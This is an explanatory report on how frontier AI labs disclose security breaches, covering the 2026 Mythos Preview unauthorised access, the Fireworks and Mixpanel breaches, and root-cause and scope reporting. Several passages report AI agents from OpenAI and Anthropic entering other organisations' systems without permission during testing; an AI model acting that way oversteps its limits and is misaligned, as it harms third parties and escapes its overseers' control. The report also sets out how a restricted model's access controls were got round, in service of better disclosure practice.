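# Public Reporting of Security Breaches at Frontier AI Labs: What a Remediation Report Should Contain and When It Is Due

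## What counts as a breach, and what kinds of disclosure there are

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A security breach occurs when someone gets into one of the lab's models, accounts or systems without permission, whether or not they copy anything. The lab must then decide whom to tell, how much to say and how soon.

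Banks and hospitals face the same decision when they lose customer records. A lab's case differs because its product may itself be dangerous in the wrong hands, and because the lab has usually told the public how it controls that danger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's reason, which was that broad availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. A restricted release like this is also a safety claim, a public statement that a risk is under control. The claim holds only as long as the restriction does, so the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that same month mattered to people beyond Anthropic's partners.

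### Credentials, access control and vendors

A credential is what a person or program presents to prove that it is allowed into a system, such as a password, a login token, or an API key (a string of characters that identifies a customer's software when it sends requests to a model). Companies often call the credentials that programs use "secrets". Access control is the set of rules that set what the holder of a given credential may do in the system. Either can fail without the other. An attacker can use a stolen key even when the access rules are sound, and lax rules can let a legitimate user reach parts of the system they shouldn't.

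Labs also depend on cloud providers, contractors and sellers of analytics tools, any of which may open a way to a lab's models or data. A vendor environment is a contractor's or supplier's system through which someone can reach a lab's model. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers but is not a frontier lab, provided an example in October 2026. Intruders first used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Later that month, an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' machines, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

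The breach then harmed the users of Fireworks' customers. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained transcripts of users' conversations with the AI features of Notion, a maker of workplace software, without breaking into Notion's own systems. Uber also used Fireworks, and Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports 3,430 exposed driver's licences in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Most of those drivers had presumably never heard of Fireworks.

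### Four kinds of event

The word "breach" covers events that differ a good deal in what they put at risk and in how much a lab can undo.

One kind of breach is the use of a model through someone else's account, which security companies call LLMjacking. Criminals do this on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that a Symantec decoy posing as an unprotected AI service logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. The intruder stays anonymous, avoids the provider's bans and leaves the victim with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites the security firm Mandiant, which found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals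 that reached $1 million at some organisations.

For a frontier lab, the intruder's access to the model is a bigger worry than the lost money. If the model is under restricted release, the intruder has been using something the lab judged too dangerous for general release. The lab can stop this by cancelling the key, but it cannot take back what the model has already produced for the intruder. "We have revoked the access" therefore means that the intrusion is over, but leaves open what the intruder did with the model.

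A second kind of event is the exposure of a lab's internal or customer data. In November 2025 an attacker took a dataset from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed product usage for OpenAI. The dataset held names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who use OpenAI's models through its developer platform. OpenAI said it did not include passwords, payment information or government IDs. A security adviser pointed out in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* that an attacker can still combine a name, an email address and a city into a convincing fraudulent message.

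Here the lab can undo only part of the damage. When an attacker got into NEAR AI, a smaller AI company, in November 2026, the company revoked sessions and replaced credentials, but this could not recover the account details of about 100 users that the attacker had already downloaded, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). Deleting a chat also doesn't cancel an API key that a customer pasted into it, so the customer has to replace the key at the service that issued it.

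Copying model weights is a different kind of breach. Weights are the learned numbers that, according to the American research organisation RAND, encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the lab's monitoring and without an account the lab could close. The closest comparison is with models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that once such weights are out, hosting sites can deter casual users by removing their copies, but determined users can still find copies that others have kept. Theft would be worse than release in one respect, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a lab's most capable model without facing any of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures on a legitimate developer.

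Distillation, which people also call theft, is different from copying weights. In distillation a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model, a technique that Just Security describes as well established and often legitimate. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used it at industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. The firms could do this by using the models, without a copy of the weights. If they lacked the lab's permission, this counts as unauthorised use of a model. A lab can close the accounts, but that does not remove what the student model has already learned.

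The last kind of event is an AI-agent intrusion, in which a lab's own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, enter another organisation's systems without permission. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The other organisation's data is at risk, and it has to replace the credentials. But the lab holds the records of what its agents did, and it can delete whatever they brought back, which no one can expect an ordinary attacker to do. The lab should therefore tell the people affected what happened, because they may have no other way to find out. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, said in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that labs and government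 evaluators need the ability to contain such agents, monitor them and tell affected parties, and that none of this exists yet.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they found reports of other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

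The later Fireworks breach did involve models. Claims Journal quotes the company as saying that for a limited set of accounts the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a summary of the company's bulletin for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes these as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The breach therefore exposed weights, but a half-trained model of unknown quality is a much smaller loss than a frontier model stolen from a frontier lab.

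The finding up to December 2025 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a theft enters the public record only if the victim notices it, confirms it and tells someone. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim has no missing file to notice. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, who are presumably also the best at leaving no trace. The finding is therefore evidence that weight theft is not common and clumsy, but only weak evidence about whether rare, skilful theft occurs.

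### Three hard cases

The definition of unauthorised access turns on whom the lab permitted to use what. Some cases strain it.

Suppose a lab hires a contractor to test one model, and he finds that his login also opens an unreleased one and uses it. This is unauthorised access, even though he used his own valid login, because the lab had not permitted it. Delaney and colleagues likewise count contractors with privileged access among insider threats, alongside employees. There is some reason to leave the question of blame to the lab and a contractor it already trusted, particularly if nobody had told him the limits of his job. The lab should still report the incident, because the same access control would let anyone who stole his login use the unreleased model.

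Suppose an unreleased model appears by mistake in a product's menu. If users see only its name, the lab has leaked a little internal information, and calling that a breach would be a stretch. If the menu entry works, members of the public can run a model that the lab had not decided to release. Their access is unauthorised because the lab did not approve it, although they did nothing wrong by using a model the lab had put in front of them. If the lab had said that only selected organisations could use the model, that statement was false while the entry worked, and people who relied on it have a reason to know.

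The third case is an intrusion at a supplier that reveals only where a model runs, such as the cloud provider and the address. Nobody used or copied the model. This is about the mildest form of internal data exposure, and the information is useful mainly to the next intruder. It counts as a breach under the definition used here, but announcing it publicly right away could do more harm than good by pointing others to the address. A broad definition of a breach should therefore not automatically require telling the public about every one. Laws on reportable incidents have their own criteria for what must be reported.

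### Notification, public notice, remediation report

"Disclosure", like "breach", is used loosely. It can mean a notification, which is a message, often confidential, to affected parties or an authority. It can also mean a public notice, which is the first public statement that an incident has occurred, or a remediation report, which is a later public account of the cause, scope, fixes and remaining risk. Scope covers which systems, models, data and people the breach reached, and for how long.

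These disclosures need not come in that order, and they can come together. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still checking whether the intrusion had reached partner or customer data, and promised to contact any affected parties directly. NEAR AI's first account, published one day after the attacker could have been watching user requests on its server, already named the flaw, the number of users affected and the credentials replaced. That is possible for a small incident on one server, but a lab that discovers a long intrusion through a contractor will rarely know enough on the second day. A public notice that admits this is more useful than a confident one that the lab has to correct.

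Vulnerability disclosure is separate from all of this. It means reporting a flaw to the company that can repair it, whether or not an intruder has used it. For example, in October 2026 researchers at the firm Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let them move reasoning traces, a model's intermediate working, from one model to another. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the flaw could have made it cheaper to distil a rival system. The finding does not by itself show that anyone had exploited the flaw.

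A single event can call for both public disclosure of a breach and private disclosure of a software flaw. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and it separately reported a previously unknown software flaw to the vendor without describing it publicly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects other people who run the same software, but that doesn't justify keeping the intrusion secret.

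Vulnerability disclosure is also the better studied of the two. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked whether 264 AI vendors from lists kept by the research firm Gartner had a policy telling outside researchers how to report flaws. They found no policy at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific vulnerabilities. When policies addressed such matters, they mostly invited reports of model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers (in scope 90% of the time), and of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model (71%). They seldom invited reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (27%).

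Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that say clearly which AI reports they want, 115 that accept reports but don't mention AI, and 103 that reject AI reports or offer no channel. A missing channel matters for breaches too, because an outsider who notices an exposed system has nobody to tell. But the figures don't measure how a vendor behaves after an intrusion, and a company that pays researchers generously for finding flaws may still keep quiet about a break-in.

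### Five dates

Readers need five dates to judge whether a lab disclosed promptly: when the access began, when the lab detected it, when the lab told the affected parties, when it told the public, and when it published the full report. The detection date is the day someone at the lab first had evidence of the access, even if the lab confirmed it later. If a supplier noticed the access first, the report should also include the date the supplier noticed it.

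Consider an invented lab. A stranger steals a partner company's key and uses it to run a model under restricted release.

| Date | What happens | Days since access began | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Access begins | 0 | – |
| 29 March | The lab detects it and cancels the key | 28 | 0 |
| 1 April | The lab tells the partner | 31 | 3 |
| 20 April | The lab tells the public | 50 | 22 |
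| 15 June | The full report appears | 106 | 78 |

On 20 April the lab writes on its website, "We disclosed within three days." The lab did message its partner within three days of detecting the breach. But a member of the public who reads the statement will take "disclosed" to mean "told the public", which took 22 days.

The sentence can also be true in a second way. If the lab's investigators formally confirmed the breach on 17 April, the public notice also came within three days, counted from confirmation. But a lab decides for itself when it has confirmed a breach, so detection is the better starting point.

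The lab did not know about the breach for the first 28 of the 50 days, so it would be just as misleading to accuse it of 50 days of silence. The first 28 days reflect on its monitoring and the remaining 22 on its candour. Readers need both numbers because a lab may be slow to detect a breach but quick to disclose it, or the reverse.

A company may learn the scope of a breach in pieces. Fireworks discovered its first intrusion on 6 October 2026 and, by 杨's account, published a bulletin three days later, on 9 October. At that point it knew only that someone had reached internal secrets. It detected the second intrusion on 24 October, the day the intruder reached its development machines. Notion first heard from Fireworks nine days later, on 2 November, and understood at the time that only synthetic test data was involved. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might have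 leaked, on 8 November the list of compromised data was final, and on 9 November Notion began to tell its own customers, according to UA.News. Uber's drivers were as far removed from Fireworks as Notion's customers were. The notices they received date the hack to 9 October, the day of the first bulletin, although Fireworks had discovered it on 6 October.

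## The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Most of the five dates are missing for the Claude Mythos Preview incident. A small group used the model without permission and, by its own account, had been doing so for about two weeks before the public heard of it. Nearly everything known about how the group did this comes from one anonymous person with a stake in the story. Anthropic confirmed a few points, and a California state agency later recorded one more.

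### What Anthropic restricted, and why

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their own software, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that around 40 more organisations had access. Anthropic also promised $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

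Anthropic's warning that wider access would speed up attacks rested on its own tests. The company said the model had found thousands of flaws that software makers did not yet know about, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks for them. Engineers with no security training could request such an attack in the evening and have it by morning. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The article also cites Mozilla, which said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

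Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". If he was right, the unauthorised use put less at risk than the announcement implied. But Anthropic could hardly offer that as a defence without giving up its reason for restricting the model.

### What the group claimed and what reporters saw

Bloomberg broke the news on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A person who requested anonymity for fear of reprisal told the reporters that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search unsecured websites for details that labs have left there.

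Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* contains the longest public extract of the article. In it, the same person also claims that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. The person says the group had given Mythos no cybersecurity tasks, and had asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. The person also says the group had access to a "slew" of other unreleased Anthropic models.

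Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* takes the source to be a member of the group, which seems the natural reading. A member has a reason to describe the use as harmless and, in a forum devoted to unreleased models, may also have a reason to exaggerate how many the group could reach. The claims about prompts and about other models therefore both need checking, since the first could understate the harm and the second could overstate the group's access.

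SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that the source's side gave reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day. It cannot establish how many people had been using it or what they had typed over the previous two weeks. The screenshots might help with the earlier period, but the group chose which ones to hand over.

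Anthropic confirmed even less. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report "claiming unauthorized access" to the model through one of its vendor environments, and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Read strictly, this confirms that there was an investigation and identifies where Anthropic was looking. The start date, the size of the group and the harmless websites are still supported only by the source's account.

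### The route, and the earlier breach at Mercor

According to Bloomberg's source, someone in the group had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software for that work. The group combined this access with a guess about where Mythos Preview ran, based on how Anthropic had laid out the addresses of earlier models. It learned the layout from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers.

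Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that a hacker group called TeamPCP had compromised. A different group, Lapsus$, deliberately targeted Mercor and got in through the compromised tool. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including the profiles and personal information of job applicants. Several class-action lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

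The layout of Anthropic's model addresses must have looked like one of the less important items in a theft of that size, because nobody could have run a model with it alone. It became valuable when somebody who already had a contractor's access used it to look for a model that Anthropic had not yet announced, or had announced only that day. A supplier that judges each stolen item by itself may not think to warn a lab about this one. It would be useful to know whether Mercor warned Anthropic and whether Anthropic could have changed the addresses before 7 April.

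Press accounts differ on how much the contractor's access mattered. SiliconANGLE reports that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor. The Next Web puts the guessed address first and describes the contractor's worker as involved "at least in part". The difference affects the remedy. If the group needed one person's login, cancelling it shuts them out, although other contractors' logins may give the same access. If the address alone was enough, anyone who guessed it could have got in, and Anthropic would have to look for users outside this group.

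According to the source, the group went looking for the model and disguised what it was doing. That is less innocent than a contractor stumbling on an unreleased model through his own login.

### The public statements in order

On 22 April, the day after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic confirmed its investigation by email to CBS News. The company had so far detected no breach outside its vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. How reassuring this is depends on how well Anthropic could detect a breach, and its public statements don't establish whether it noticed the group's access before Bloomberg reported it. If it first heard of the group from Bloomberg, its monitoring had missed two weeks of regular use at that vendor, which makes the lack of detections elsewhere less reassuring. If it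 had noticed earlier, the statement deserves more weight, but the company also knew about the access before the public did.

On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune reported that Anthropic had not immediately replied to his request for comment. Citing Bloomberg, he wrote that the group still had access.

The next account of the access is *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a state body that shares warnings about cyber threats. It states that, according to Anthropic, the access "has been revoked" and that the company "reports no other access control concerns". The bulletin gives no date for the revocation and cites no specific statement by Anthropic.

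The bulletin is a second-hand source with some slips. It dates the release of Mythos to 14 April, a week late. It also cites published reporting for its count of "three individuals", whereas Reuters, which the Center lists among its sources, repeated Bloomberg's "handful" in the version carried as Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). These slips are a reason not to rely on the bulletin's exact wording, but they don't cast doubt on its report that Anthropic cut off the access, which is the obvious thing for a company to do once it knows.

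That matters for how to read "no other access control concerns", because the source had claimed access to other unreleased models. The claim may have been false, or it may have been true but less alarming than it sounded, if the contractor's job included evaluating some of those models. Anthropic may also have found the wider access and closed it along with the rest, and it could say in one sentence which of these happened.

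The information about the five dates is therefore limited. According to the group, access began on 7 April. Anthropic knew by 21 April at the latest, the day the public learned of the access from a news organisation. The public record described here does not show whether or when Anthropic told its Glasswing partners. Fourteen days passed between the claimed start and the public news, and it is unclear how long Anthropic knew during that time.

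### The search for a later account

News searches found no later account from Anthropic of what had happened, though one may exist. The company may also have explained more to its partners or the authorities in private. Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview, but the report was already online on 7 April, so it cannot cover what the group did afterwards.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, on 26 October, more than six months after the access. Nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that hackers or insiders could gain unauthorised access to its proprietary data, including information about its models. This warning is too general to answer questions about the particular group involved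 in the April access.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the filing also discloses that Anthropic delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic deserves credit for accepting a real setback against its competitors. But protecting the weights would not stop someone with a contractor's login from using a model they were not authorised to access.

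Anthropic has given fuller accounts of separate incidents involving its own AI agents. It published counts and its review method, a scan of about 481 million transcripts, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers another separate matter, the reported access to Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

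Meanwhile, Anthropic planned to announce on 2 June that it was extending the restricted release to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, some of them in power and healthcare. This would bring the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new participants had an interest in knowing what Anthropic had changed since April.

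### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic's conduct can reasonably be defended. It gave Bloomberg a statement, confirmed the investigation to CBS News a day later, and had cut off the access within a week of the story. It limited its claims to what it had found so far. Naming the vendor during an investigation might have led other people to try the same method, and Bloomberg also withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. Project Glasswing aimed to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. That did not require perfect secrecy, and a few people building websites would not have reduced the defenders' lead much. The Next Web similarly judged that the access undermined the logic of the release without entirely defeating it, but warned that the group's good intentions were not a reliable safeguard.

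Critics mostly objected that the intrusion had been so easy. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, said that it took a contractor, a pattern of addresses and a guess on the first day, so the controlled release had failed before the model's abilities became relevant. Advisers at the research firm IANS also stressed the ordinary techniques and the persistent risk from vendors and contractors in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). This criticism holds even if the group did nothing harmful, because a contractor with worse intentions could presumably have gained access the same way.

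David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen, since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. That is plausible, and more so for 200 organisations than for 50. He also said that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. That is a guess, because although a capable state could certainly recruit a contractor, nothing known about this group is evidence that a state did so.

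Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software complained instead that Anthropic's marketing amounted to a challenge to gain access. It may have had that effect on members of a forum that collects unreleased models. But a lab has to give some reason for restricting a dangerous model, and any honest reason will make the model sound interesting.

Anthropic may also have had legal reasons for caution. It was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web points out that Anthropic's case rested partly on the rigour of its access controls. A detailed account of a failure could have been used against the company in court, though a good account of the repair might have helped.

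Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) asks whether the restricted rollout was ever secure. The answer depends on details that Anthropic and its vendor are best placed to supply. The table lists the questions a remediation report would have to answer.

| Question | What the public record holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How many people used the model? | "A handful", according to Bloomberg's source; three, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center | A count from access records, and whether anyone passed the access on |
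| For how long? | From 7 April, by the group's account, to some point between 21 and 28 April, so two to three weeks | The confirmed first use, the day Anthropic noticed, and the day it cut off the access |
| What prompts did they give it? | Simple websites and no cybersecurity tasks, by the source's account in Slashdot's extract | Whether the logs agree, and whether complete logs exist |
| Which credentials did they use? | Those of a contractor's worker, according to SiliconANGLE | Whether the group shared one login or used several, and what else those logins could open |
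| Which vendor was involved? | A company that evaluates Anthropic's models; Bloomberg withheld its name | Whether other vendors had the same weakness |
| Did they reach other unreleased models? | The source claimed so; Anthropic reported no other access control concerns | Which models, if any, and whether the contractor had permission to use them |
| What changed afterwards? | Anthropic revoked the access | Whether it also changed vendors' permissions, model addresses or monitoring before it expanded the release in June |

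## Root cause and scope: what the report must explain

The Mythos Preview incident left questions open about what the group reached and why it could get in at all. A remediation report has to answer both. When explaining why the intruder could get in, a lab may be tempted to stop at the login that was used, because that answer is true and mostly concerns someone outside the lab.

### Levels of cause

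In an invented example, a lab pays an outside firm with 300 graders to rate the answers of a model that is already on sale. One grader uses the same password on a hobby website. Thieves steal the website's passwords, and one of them uses the grader's to log in to the lab's grading system. The login also gives access to a second model, which is under restricted release, and the thief uses that model for 60 days. The breach ends when a clerk at the grading firm asks why the grader, who left in January, has logged so many hours in March and April.

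After a breach, a lab might cancel the password involved and announce that "a contractor's password was misused". That explains only how the intruder got in. The report must also explain why no control stopped the intruder at that point, why monitoring didn't catch the intruder soon afterwards, and which management decision left both weak.

| Level | What went wrong at the invented lab | What remains if the lab repairs only this |
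|---|---|---|
| Entry step | A thief used a former grader's password | The other 299 passwords still open the restricted model |
| Control | The login required no second proof of identity, outlived the grader's job and opened more than the job needed | A thief who gets past the new controls can again stay for weeks |
| Monitoring | The grading firm kept the login records, and nobody at the lab saw them | The lab notices the next thief sooner but still lets him in |
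| Management decision | To meet a launch date, the lab postponed moving suppliers onto its own login system and put nobody in charge of the gap | The old weaknesses stay until someone carries out the new decision |

Someone who reads only the announcement cannot tell whether the other 299 passwords are safe. The announcement also blames a grader for reusing a password, though the lab should have expected a few people in any group of 300 to do so.

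"Root cause" usually means the failure without which the breach would not have happened. The invented breach has several by that test, because the thief would have failed if either the lab had required a second proof of identity or the firm had closed the account in January. Weak monitoring is not strictly a root cause, since the thief would have got in anyway, but it explains most of the 60 days. A report should therefore describe every level and not spend much effort choosing a single root cause. Each cause has an earlier one (the launch date, for example, came from competition with other labs), so a practical place to stop tracing back is the last decision that someone at the lab made and could make differently next time.

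The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is an example of a report that explains a breach at every level. In May and June 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558, which the Board linked to China's government, got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group got in by forging login tokens with a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a login is genuine.

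The Board then asked why the key still worked. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing keys of this type that year after a large cloud outage linked to the manual replacement process. A separate flaw let a key for consumer accounts open business mailboxes. Microsoft had no system to warn staff about old keys, and it didn't spot the forged tokens. The State Department did, using its own alert rule and a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Board criticised Microsoft's decisions to stop replacing the keys and not to prioritise an automatic system. A report that said only that hackers stole a key would have been accurate, but it would have left out these causes.

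A lab can disclose its own part in a breach. Anthropic's AI agents entered other organisations' systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security and two faults in how the models behaved, as well as a misconfiguration in a supplier's test environment, which the company could easily have given as the only cause.

### What scope means for a model

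When a company loses customer records, scope is mostly a matter of whose records they were and what they contained. For a model, a report should cover the following:

- How many accounts or keys the intruder used, and what else each of them could open.
- The first and last confirmed use, with a warning if the records go back no further than the first one.
- The number and kind of prompts. A thousand requests for web pages and a thousand requests for working cyberattacks give the same count.
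- What the model returned. The lab can't see what the intruder saved, so it should assume he kept all of it.
- Whether the intruder could reach the model weights, or details of the safeguards. Someone who learns how a filter recognises dangerous requests can use that knowledge later through an ordinary paid account.
- What the intruder could have done with the access, set beside what the records show that he did.

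The lab can describe the prompts only if it has them, and some business customers prefer that it doesn't. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store what customers type or what the model answers. This protects customers' secrets, including from intruders. But if someone breaks into such an account, the lab may have little evidence beyond what the monitor flagged. The lab should then state in its report that nobody can check the prompts.

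The last item on the list, what the intruders could have done but did not, is easy to leave out. Microsoft was confident that Storm-0558 had used the key only on email. The Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications, and the security company Wiz had reached a similar conclusion ten days after Microsoft's first notice. Microsoft believed the group had held back after weighing what it wanted against the chance of being caught. Even if that is right, a customer deciding how far to trust the cloud needs to know what the key would have allowed. Similarly, the people who used Mythos Preview say they asked for simple websites, but a report should also cover what else their access would have allowed.

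A company can also publish a firm figure for a breach's possible reach early on. In January 2022 an intruder got into Sitel, a customer support supplier to Okta, whose software handles logins for other companies. Okta (2022) counted every customer whose account any Sitel support engineer had opened during the five days the intruder had access. It gave the total, 366, as the maximum potential impact, and reported its conclusions once an outside firm had produced a forensic report. That maximum was reliable only if the five-day window was correct. Still, a lab could state within days which models a stolen login could open and how many requests the intruder sent with it, then lower the figure as it learns more. Customers will accept that more easily than a low first figure that keeps rising.

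### When "no evidence of" is informative

A lab can truthfully write "we have no evidence that the intruder opened our safeguard documents" if it searched records that would show this and found nothing, or if it had no such records. Readers learn much from the statement only in the first case.

Take the invented breach again. The grading firm's billing records show that the thief had access for 60 days. The lab keeps detailed logs for 30 days and covers only half of the systems he could reach. If it saves the logs on the day it discovers him, it holds days 31 to 60 for half the systems, which is a quarter of what it would need:

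30/60 × 1/2 = 1/4

If the thief opened the safeguard documents once, on a random day and a random system, a perfect search of the logs has a 25% chance of finding that access. In the other 75% of cases, the lab can truthfully report that it found no evidence of it.

The effect on a reader's beliefs follows from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the probability that the thief opened the documents, as judged before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, then after an empty search the probability is

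*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *d* is 25%, a reader whose estimate started at 50% should still be at about 43% after learning that the search found nothing. If the logs had been good enough to make *d* 95%, the same announcement should lower the estimate to about 5%.

Patchy logs are more likely to catch repeated activity. If the thief opened such documents ten times, each time on a random day and system, the chance that the lab missed every one is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6%. But if the thief always used the same system, there is an even chance that it was one without logs, in which case extra visits would not make detection more likely. A finding of "no evidence" from this lab is therefore decent evidence against widespread snooping, but poor evidence against a careful thief who stayed on one system.

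These figures make the lab's log coverage look more useful than it is. An intruder probably explores most in the first few days, and the lab has lost the logs from those days. If it takes another ten days to stop automatically deleting old logs, it keeps only those from days 41 to 60, and its coverage falls from a quarter to a sixth.

Keeping logs for only a short time can also distort the start date. Microsoft said publicly that the email intrusion began on 15 May 2023, about a month before the State Department raised the alarm. The Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because companies commonly keep such logs for only 30 days. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the group got into the department's data, but later logs put the date at 6 June.

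Investigators can miss evidence in good logs if they search for the wrong type of event. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into the system where Okta's customers upload files for its support staff. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains that Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing the suspicious downloads in its logs. The system recorded one type of event when a user opened a file from within a support case and another when a user went straight to the list of files, as the intruder had done. Okta had looked for the first type. It found the second after a customer, the security company BeyondTrust, supplied an IP address that the intruder had used.

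A lab whose search finds no new incidents can still report the search in enough detail for readers to judge it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan for intrusions by its AI agents, over about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million for review by a Claude model, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The search did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it could detect cases of this kind. Cases its designers did not already know about would have been a stronger test.

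Anthropic gave no such account of its search in April, when it told CBS News that it had "so far" detected nothing outside the vendor's environment. A better statement for the invented lab would be: "We found no access to safeguard documents on systems A and B from day 31 to day 60. We have no logs for systems C and D, or for the first 30 days."

### Three accounts that changed

Microsoft's mistake concerned the cause. On 6 September 2023, 82 days after the State Department alerted it, the company announced that it had finished its technical investigation. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gives a detailed account of how the key got out. A system that signed logins crashed in April 2021, producing a "dump", a snapshot of the failed program. A software error left the key in the dump, staff moved the dump to a less protected network,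 and Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could open it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this account "the most probable mechanism", but it presented the key's presence in the dump as a finding.

Microsoft had found no such dump. It realised this soon after publication and told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November. But it did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original and after repeated questions from the Board. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material".

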